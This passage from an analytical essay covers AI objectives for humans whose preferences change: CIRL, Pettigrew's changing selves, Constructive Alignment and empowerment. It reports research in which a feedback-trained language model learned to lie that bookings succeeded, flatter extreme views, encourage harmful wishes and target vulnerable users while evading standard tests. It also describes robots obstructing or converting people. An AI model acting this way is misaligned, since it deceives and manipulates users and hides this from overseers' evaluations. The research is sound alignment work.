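The initial-reward objective, Σ R_{θ₀}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), scores every step by the preferences Bob had at the start. It is an obvious alternative if real-time reward gives the AI a reason to change Bob, because his later preferences don't count and the AI seems to have nothing to gain by changing them.

Carroll and colleagues adapt a counterexample from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He won't pursue it by himself, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he does become a poet, he will hate it. Under initial reward, the assistant turns him into a poet and then keeps encouraging him to remain one, because that is what the original Derek wanted. Once he is a poet, Derek scores his own life at −10 per step, or −500 after 50 steps. The assistant ignores these scores, so its policy would be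 the same however low they were.

The initial objective therefore does give the assistant an incentive to influence Derek, even away from the preferences it is serving, because he can get what he wants only if he stops wanting it. Under real-time reward, which went wrong with Bob, the assistant would leave Derek alone, so neither objective is safer in general.

Optimizing initial reward can also cause lock-in, in which the AI keeps a person from changing. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns what he wants. It will show him conspiracy theories at every step, and if he recovers, it will convert him again. Asking him regularly whether his preferences have changed may not help, because if the AI has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will say he wants to remain one.

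### Eight choices of judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Influence it can reward | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step scores that step | Creating someone who gives higher scores | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end scores everything | Creating someone who approves of what happened | Converts Bob even with a horizon of one step |
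| Initial reward | The person at the start scores everything | Keeping the first preferences, or changing them to reach the first goals | Locks in a converted Bob and makes Derek miserable |
| Natural-shifts reward | The people they would have become without the AI | Whatever those people would approve of | Makes Derek miserable, since without the AI he would still want to be a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI must leave the natural course of θ unchanged | None | Rules out helpful influence and often leaves only inaction |
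| Myopic reward | The person now scores only the present step | Influence that pays off immediately | Chooses clickbait and pushes Derek into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One reward function that somebody has selected as correct | Whatever serves that function, including moving the person away from it | Somebody has to select it |
| ParetoUD | Every θ that the person could reach, each comparing the AI with inaction | Only influence that none of them considers worse than inaction | Often allows only inaction |

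The last objective combines two conditions. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π as θ scores it. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ.

The AI must choose a Pareto-efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better for some θ without being worse for another. Unlike real-time reward, this rule never adds together the scores of different versions.

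Under ParetoUD, the AI would not convert Bob, because natural Bob rates each conspiracy it shows 110 points below inaction. For the same reason, the trainer couldn't nudge Diana. *Constructive Alignment* concludes that robustness reduces alignment to triviality unless we also say how to evaluate changes in preferences. That is true of Bob and Diana but not of every case. Carroll and colleagues also describe Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook would prefer that the AI had encouraged cooking, and Taylor the teacher would prefer that it had encouraged teaching, but all versions of Taylor agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome. ParetoUD allows the AI to encourage either career but doesn't determine which.

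Existing training methods already involve a choice of judge, usually unstated. A recommender trained on clicks over a long period comes closest to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. When people rate a chatbot's answer after reading it, the objective resembles final reward if each word counts as a step, and myopic reward if the whole answer counts as one step. Carroll and colleagues stress that these matches are rough and depend on several simplifying assumptions. In practice, the learned reward may blend the judgements of many people in many states of mind, in proportions nobody chose.

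### Serving the θ drawn at the start

In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues class inverse reinforcement learning as roughly an initial-reward method, assuming that giving demonstrations doesn't change the person. The robot learns a reward function from the person at the start and maximises it for as long as it operates. The apprenticeship games in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' CIRL paper have this structure, so if the human's preferences change during deployment, the robot still acts on the ones it was taught. It will help Derek become a poet regardless of how he feels about it.

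A CIRL robot that keeps observing Ines makes a different mistake. It treats her later behaviour as more evidence about the same θ, so it ends up serving a mixture of her earlier and later preferences. Describing it as serving her initial reward is most accurate early on, when most of its evidence comes from her original preferences.

Such a robot will never plan to change what Ines wants or to keep it the same, because in its model nothing can affect θ. It can still do either by accident. If its excellent coffee keeps her from losing her taste for coffee, the robot has caused lock-in without planning to.

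Giving the robot a more accurate model, in which its actions can change the human's tastes, might not be an improvement. Carroll and colleagues work through what could happen in a version of the cooking game Overcooked, where a human and a robot make soup together. Each finished dish is worth 25 points, and the human also gets θ points for each onion she delivers and 1 − θ for each plate. Doing a task makes her like it more. Delivering an onion moves θ halfway to 1, and delivering a plate halves it. If she starts at θ = 0, caring only about plates, delivering three onions in a row will raise θ to 0.875.

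Each dish takes three onions but only one plate, so an onion lover can earn up to 2 points more per dish than a plate lover. A robot that maximises real-time reward therefore has a reason to block the plates until the human gives up and starts delivering onions. A robot that maximises initial reward should instead block her if she decides to take an onion to the pot, even though the onion would help with the soup, because she might come to like delivering onions. Both robots understand her better than the CIRL robot does, and both use that understanding to obstruct her.

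The fixed parameter gives some protection, because a robot won't try to change Ines if its model treats that as impossible. But this protection isn't reliable, because leaving influence out of the model doesn't stop it from happening. Carroll and colleagues compare ignoring influence with trying to make an algorithm fair by hiding people's race or sex from it. The protection also disappears if the designer trains the robot by trial and error on real people's reactions, because training can then find policies that work by changing people, even if the robot has no model of how they change.

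### Questions that change the answer

In CIRL, a question can only reveal θ, but in a DR-MDP it can also change θ, like any other action. When a robot asks Ines how far from her laptop it should carry the coffee, she may never have thought about it. Her answer could report a preference she already had or one she formed when asked. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, people gave better corrections after the robot's explanations, which fits either possibility.

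The distinction matters most for a robot that serves real-time reward, because it could choose questions for the preferences they create as well as for what they reveal. For example, "Would you like to try something lighter than coffee today?" gathers information but also makes tea sound attractive. If tea is easier to bring, the robot gains by asking this way, even if everything it says is true.

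*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how to influence people so that their stated preferences fit the model the learner uses to interpret them. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually learns from people's choices between examples of behaviour, so it needs an assumption about how they choose. They might favour the example that collects more reward, for instance, or the one whose decisions come closer to the best available. The paper considers three such preference models. Its notation includes one true reward function, r, and the learner's approximation of it, so the intended influence is on how people express what they want. This could make θ easier to infer without changing it. In a DR-MDP, one would also have to check whether the procedure changed r.

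The human may foresee the AI's influence and act to avoid it. Suppose natural Bob can click on one odd video, which would give him 5 points of amusement, before his ten steps begin. If he clicks, the AI will show him conspiracies at every step; otherwise it will do nothing. By his present standards, clicking is worth 5 − 1,000, or −995, and not clicking is worth 100. So he doesn't click, although he would have enjoyed the video. A literal AI will conclude that the video doesn't interest him. A pragmatic AI that knows he can foresee its influence might realise that he was interested but feared what would follow. The participant in Cen and colleagues' music study who didn't want to be pigeonholed may have been withholding information for a similar reason.

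Other people may teach more because they expect to change. When Alice asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, she was teaching it her present preference so that it would resist her future one. A robot that discounts old evidence because people's tastes drift would weaken the effect of this teaching.

The human therefore also has to choose which θ to judge outcomes by. If Bob judged each step by the θ he would have at that step, clicking would be worth 805 points, and he should welcome the change in his values. If the robot maximizes this real-time reward while Bob cares about his present values, they no longer share a reward, and Bob has a reason to mislead the robot.

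For example, natural Bob could exaggerate. To make inaction the better policy over ten steps, he would have to report a score below −800 for being shown conspiracies. But influenced Bob can exaggerate too. If natural Bob reports −801, influenced Bob can reverse the result by reporting 101 instead of 100, because he scores nine steps and natural Bob scores only one. Natural Bob can then report an even lower score, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest never settles. The regress between Ines and her robot over the coffee tin settled because they wanted the same outcome, but the two versions of Bob want opposite outcomes, so only an outside limit on what they can report would stop them.

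Neither CIRL nor the DR-MDP covers this situation. CIRL's human plans around the robot's learning but her θ is fixed, while the DR-MDP lets θ change but doesn't model the person as planning. Mahajan's 2011 result allows both, as long as the two players share a single score for everything that happens. It could handle a human who foresees the robot's influence and agrees with the robot about whose judgement counts. A theory of teaching for someone like Bob would also need to specify what his earlier and later selves owe each other, and how the robot should interpret his silence when those selves disagree.

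### What language models have changed so far

Experiments show that training a language model can produce the kind of behaviour these theoretical models predict. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. Its behaviour was almost entirely acceptable at first, but within a few rounds of training it had learned harmful behaviour in all four settings tested.

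| Setting | What the model learned to do | What it changed in the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Encourage a harmful wish that the user already had | The rating |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking worked, or talk the user out of it | Beliefs, and sometimes plans |
| Advice on a first harmful act, such as trying smoking | Leave out the drawbacks | The choice, and later ratings |
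| Political questions | Agree with the user, however extreme the view | The rating |

The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the model's short planning horizon did not prevent the problem. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also tested a mix of users in which only some were receptive to harmful encouragement. Even when only 2 percent were receptive, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while treating nearly everyone else properly. A test on typical users could therefore miss the behaviour. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training had little effect. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations helped somewhat more but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

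This is evidence about what training rewards, but only weak evidence about how people change, because language models played all the users and the researchers decided how those users would react. In the advice setting, for instance, a user who took the harmful step had a good experience and then gave higher ratings, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Only the booking and advice settings involve a change in what the user believes or does, and neither shows that anyone's underlying preferences changed. A DR-MDP would count the false belief about the booking as a change in θ, because its θ includes beliefs, but an assistance game would not, since the user still wants the same trip.

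Later work has measured influence on real people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The experts included professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

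These results show that AI can change what people think and what they do with their money, but not that it changed what they ultimately care about. A donor may have cared about children all along and learned from the conversation how a donation could help. The researchers' explanation is consistent with this, since they attribute the AI's advantage to how quickly it could supply large amounts of information. After coaching, experts could match an AI that had to reply at human speed and length. If the AI persuaded donors mainly by giving them information, their θ in the assistance game may have stayed the same.

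Researchers could come closer to detecting a change in θ by randomly assigning some people to talk with the AI and others to have no conversation, as a practical version of the inaction policy. They would give both groups the same facts and, months later, compare their choices on questions the AI had never discussed. If the groups still chose differently, new beliefs about the original topic would be a less likely explanation. But the conversation could have left people with a habit, as may have happened to the players who kept rejecting unfair offers in Treiman and colleagues' experiments.

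## What could replace a fixed reward parameter?

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives. All of them need somebody's preferences to score the outcome, and each has a serious drawback. A designer can still keep θ and try to decide whose preferences it represents, or can give the robot a different goal.

### Keeping θ

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2016 CIRL paper, still builds on the same idea in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which restates three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The principles are that the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, that it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and that its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

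*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines these preferences as preferences among "lotteries over complete futures", so a single θ can cover how a person's tastes change as well as her taste for coffee. Ines may prefer spending a year slowly getting used to tea over a year in which the robot wears her down, even though she ends both years as a tea drinker. The robot holds a belief about her ranking of futures and chooses the action with the highest expected value, as in the original game.

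The main reason to keep θ is that the robot's uncertainty about it is useful. Russell points to results showing that an uncertain robot has no incentive to stop people from switching it off, and that it tends to leave things alone when it doesn't know their value. Any replacement for θ would have to recover these results.

Russell thinks the plasticity of human preferences is essential, since newborn babies lack the preferences of adults. He suggests that people acquire many of their preferences by something like inverse reinforcement learning, absorbing the ones that explain how those around them behave. He therefore gives up two of the four commitments as descriptions of people: that θ is constant and that actions can't affect it. He then asks whether the machine should help the human of 2022, the human of 2035 or some average over time, and leaves this as an open research problem. Defining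 preferences over complete futures doesn't solve it, because Ines may rank the same futures differently in 2035 than in 2022.

*Human Compatible* suggests that machines could learn meta-preferences, which are preferences about which ways of changing preferences are acceptable. The philosopher Voorhoeve examines a similar idea, "extended preferences", as a measure of welfare. These rank combinations of a situation and a type of preference, so they include what a person wants to want. Voorhoeve argues that having the preferences one wants to have is centrally important in life, but that extended preferences are very hard to use as a measure because they can change too. If Ines's meta-preferences changed, the robot would again have to decide which version to follow.

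In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell says, in reply to a different worry, that nobody he knows in the field expects to put one universal set of values into machines. Different people can each have their own θ. Perhaps successive versions of one person can too, in which case the robot needs a way to combine their θs.

### Averaging over selves

When Russell asks which human to help, he cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who spent years deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) proposes that a person should decide as if on behalf of a group of her past, present and possible future selves.

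In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now values self-direction enough that she would find police work frustrating, but police training would probably make her value conformity more. Pettigrew gives the two jobs these utilities.

| | Aneri now | Aneri later, in that job |
|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 3 | 10 |
| Conservation officer | 5 | 5 |

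The value of an option is a weighted average of the utilities that her selves would assign to it if she took it. If she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of α, then

U(option) = α · U_now(option) + (1 − α) · U_later(option).

Police work is worth 3α + 10(1 − α), or 10 − 7α, and conservation is worth 5. Aneri should therefore join the police if α is below 5/7. She can give her present self as much as 70 percent of the weight and still be right to take the job she would currently dislike.

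Pettigrew averages Aneri's utilities but not her beliefs. Someone who decides for a group can rely on her own beliefs if she has taken the others' beliefs into account, because every member wants her beliefs to be true. But the others could complain if she considered only her own values. Aneri's later self could make the same complaint, since she has to do the job.

A robot that followed this rule would predict the tastes Ines would have at each time under each plan, then take a weighted average of her scores. θ could change over time, even because of the robot's actions, but the robot would still need the weights, which become the new fixed standard. The whole second part of Pettigrew's book is about how to set them.

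The scores also have to be on a common scale. If the later Aneri's enthusiasm for police work were 6 instead of 10, the present Aneri's weight would have to be below 1/3 for police work to win. A robot that can change people could exploit this. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a person scores influence at 0 beforehand and 20 afterwards, but prefers inaction at both times. Under Pettigrew's rule, inaction keeps its original score of 5, because the influenced self never exists. Influence is worth 20(1 − α), where α is the earlier self's weight, so it scores higher than inaction whenever α is below 3/4. Pettigrew allows the weights to depend on how things turn out, so a designer could reduce the weight of selves that the robot created, but would then need a separate rule for which changes to discount.

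Pettigrew deals at length with another objection, which he illustrates with two friends, Maura and Noni, who are considering seeing a film called *Washington*. It could be a biography or a political drama. Maura would score the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and is 75 percent sure it's the biography. Noni's scores and probabilities are the other way round. Each expects a score of 1, so averaging their expectations favours going over staying at home, which both score at 0. But if they first average their scores for each possible film, both films get −1 and they should stay at home. The same reversal can happen between one person's selves when her beliefs will change along with her values.

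His solution is to describe the options in so much detail that no further detail would matter to any past, present or possible future self. This makes the recommendation stable, but a robot would need to know everything Ines might ever care about before it could compare two plans.

### The ideal of a good assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that averaging over a person's time-slices raises difficult questions about how to weight them and ignores the practical unity that makes someone one person. The paper rejects preferences as the target altogether, because people construct them from reasons and values.

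They model a decision in three stages. Ines first evaluates coffee and tea by several standards, such as flavour, health and the comfort of routine. She then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, and finally she chooses. Sometimes the second stage gives no answer, for example when someone must choose between poverty in a democracy and material security without political freedom. One option may then be neither better than, worse than, nor as good as the other. A person in this position has no complete ranking, so she can't know her θ from the start.

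Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to align a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what a person wants, and would not pretend to know the best answer to a hard choice. It would put her values ahead of a passing request that conflicts with them, let those values change without manipulating them, and refuse to help her harm others. The robot would still infer Ines's preferences, but only to assist her well. It would be trained on people's judgements about what good assistance is. They argue that chatbot training already works roughly like this, since raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally want it.

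This approach can distinguish cases that a reward function can't. Bob and Diana have the same scores, but a personal trainer who encourages exercise is doing a trainer's job, whereas a news service that converts its readers to conspiracy theories is doing its job badly. The approach's main weakness is in deciding which changes in values are "normatively acceptable". Its assistant must allow those changes, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. They want everyone with a stake to negotiate the standards, which would then replace θ as the fixed point, at least until they are renegotiated.

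They also offer a technical proposal for an assistant that works across many contexts. Let c_t be the context at time t, such as the user's current instruction. If the assistant maximises

U = Σ_t R(s_t, c_t),

it has a reason to steer the user towards instructions that are easy to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving it preferences that are complete only among histories with the same sequence of contexts. It would rank two ways of carrying out the same instructions, but would have no preference between histories with different instructions.

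One could extend this to tastes by treating Ines's current taste as the context. The robot would compare better and worse ways of serving her while she wants coffee, but would never compare a year of wanting coffee with a year of wanting tea. It would therefore have no reason to convert her to tea just because the tea is easier to reach. It would also have no reason to avoid converting her by accident, so the proposal removes a motive for influence without protecting her from it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into AI systems at scale.

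### Rules for how preferences may change

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites Zhi-Xuan and colleagues among those who recognise that preferences depend on society and context, but argues that most existing approaches still focus on which values should count and neglect the process that forms them. Its three starting axioms are that preferences are layered, that they change over time, and that people construct them through interaction. The layers are short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. They can conflict, as when someone works such long hours to support a family that the family suffers.

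The model gives the world x, the person's preferences θ and her beliefs b a joint rule of change:

(x_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) ~ P(· | x_t, θ_t, b_t, a_t, m_t).

Here a_t is the AI's action and m_t is the way it presents information, frames options and asks questions. The model does not assume that preferences are constant or independent of the AI's actions. Unlike a DR-MDP, it separates beliefs from preferences, so it can represent the difference between a donor learning something and coming to care about something new. The AI estimates the person's well-being and maximises it within five rules.

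| Rule | What it requires of the AI |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Keep the conflict between a person's layers of preference below a set limit |
| Reflective endorsement | Leave her, at the end, with few regrets about the course of events |
| Bounded influence | Keep her preferences close to where they would have gone under a baseline policy |
| Epistemic integrity | Avoid adding to factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences |
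| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants |

The rules can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's without judging their jobs or roles. If the conspiracy theories are false, showing them to Bob breaks the rule of epistemic integrity, but encouraging Diana to exercise need not break it. Reflective endorsement would not have protected Bob, because it judges events by his preferences at the end, when he approves of them. Pettigrew takes up the same difficulty in a later paper on nudges. Paul and Sunstein had pointed out that a person may find a nudge legitimate afterwards only because it changed her values.

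Bounded influence has problems in its present form. It measures the distance between the average preferences under the AI's policy π and under the baseline π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]).

The sum of Δ(t) over time must stay within a budget B, and no single Δ(t) may exceed a cap. Suppose Ines's taste is scored from −1 for only tea to 1 for only coffee, and would stay at 0 without the robot. If the robot tossed a coin to decide whether to make her want only tea or only coffee, her average taste across the two outcomes would still be 0, so the robot would use none of the budget. A small but lasting change, however, counts again at every step. A shift of 0.1 uses up a budget of 5 after 50 steps, so even a lasting love of exercise would eventually exceed any fixed budget. *Constructive Alignment* allows baselines other than the robot's absence, such as the influence of a human tutor, but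 someone has to choose which one to use.

The target is R*, the person's "true experienced well-being" over the whole history, which includes both objective flourishing and the satisfaction of preferences. The AI can't observe R* and has to estimate it from behaviour, feedback and language. So although θ may change at every step, R* is a higher-level hidden standard, with the same difficulties of inference that Armstrong and Mindermann found for θ. The limits and the baseline are also fixed choices. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that these are open modelling decisions that reflect normative commitments, and it sketches the mathematics without any experiments.

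### Values or reports of values?

*Constructive Alignment* bases its third axiom partly on research by Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and others into how people answer questions about what they want. People express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. They favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the probabilities are the same. The wording and order of survey questions also affect their answers.

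Suppose Ines chooses tea over coffee but names a higher price for coffee. Her answers can't both be straightforward reports of one θ. A fixed θ can still account for them if the robot has a separate human model, P(answer | θ, question), for each type of question, with its own biases. The reversal shows that she constructs her answers when asked, but not whether she also constructs her values. A constructivist could reply that there was no fact about which drink she preferred until someone asked, so θ was undefined rather than hidden. Her answers fit that account equally well.

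Lasting effects would be better evidence that a question changed Ines's preference. If the type of question makes no difference to what she takes from the cupboard a week later, it probably affected only her report. *Constructive Alignment* cites brain-imaging studies that found lasting changes in how the brain represents value after difficult choices. But choosing mostly changes preferences that were weak to begin with. This evidence therefore supports construction when Ines had little preference between two drinks, but gives much less reason to think that a robot's question could create or remove her love for her children.

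Even if a question creates a preference, it may violate only the commitment that no action affects θ. The commitment that θ doesn't depend on interpretation fails in a different kind of case. For example, Ines likes a coffee brought as a kindness but dislikes the same coffee brought because the robot misread her yawn. To test for this, an experiment would have to keep the drink and the question the same and vary what people believe about how the robot understood them. The research on framing and pricing does neither of these things.

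### Helping without inferring a reward

A robot might be able to help without settling any of this. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes that it should increase the human's empowerment, meaning how much her actions affect what happens later. The objective is

𝓔 = E[Σ_t γ^t · I(a_t^H; s⁺ | s_t)],

where s⁺ is the state a random number of steps into the future. I is the mutual information between that state and the human's action, the same measure that Reddy and colleagues used to score their mouse interface.

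Suppose Ines is equally likely to press either of two buttons. If the robot ignores the buttons, her press carries no information about which drink will arrive, and the robot scores 0 bits. The robot scores 1 bit if each button reliably brings a different drink, and about 0.53 bits if it gets the drink right nine times out of ten. In larger problems, the robot estimates the score by learning to predict future states from present actions, then uses reinforcement learning to increase the score. In the 2024 tests, the method outperformed earlier ones on synthetic benchmarks and also worked in Overcooked.

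The robot needs only a record of Ines's actions and what followed, not a model of how her wants produce her actions. All four commitments become unnecessary because the robot's objective doesn't include θ. The robot also gains nothing by getting her to prefer tea just because the tea is easier to reach.

The proof that empowerment is good for people still relies on an assumption about θ. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* shows that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment puts a lower limit on the square of the human's average reward. The proof assumes that she is noisily rational, that every state is reachable and that her possible reward functions are spread uniformly over all the states. In a kitchen, the last assumption would make her as likely to want a flooded floor as a cup of coffee. Real wants are far more concentrated, so we can infer little from the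 guarantee about whether the robot is expanding the options that Ines cares about.

The objective also depends on how varied Ines's behaviour is. If she always presses the coffee button, her press carries no information, so the robot scores zero even if it always brings the coffee. If she presses it 99 percent of the time, the robot can score at most 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit when she is completely undecided. A robot that could influence her tastes would therefore have a reason to keep her undecided. A robot that consistently swapped the drinks would also get the maximum score, like the fully reversed mouse. Ines could learn that the buttons are swapped, but the objective doesn't reward the robot for saving her that effort.

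These problems are less serious if empowerment is only a fallback. Russell expects a robot that knows nothing about human preferences to take "empowering" actions that expand what people can do. *Constructive Alignment* likewise gives empowerment priority only when the AI's estimate of what someone wants is uncertain, conflicted or unstable. It adds that the AI should preserve both the person's practical options and their freedom to change their beliefs and values. A robot that has learned that Ines reliably wants coffee can then stop expanding her options and make the coffee. But the robot needs a belief about what she wants in order to know when it has learned enough.
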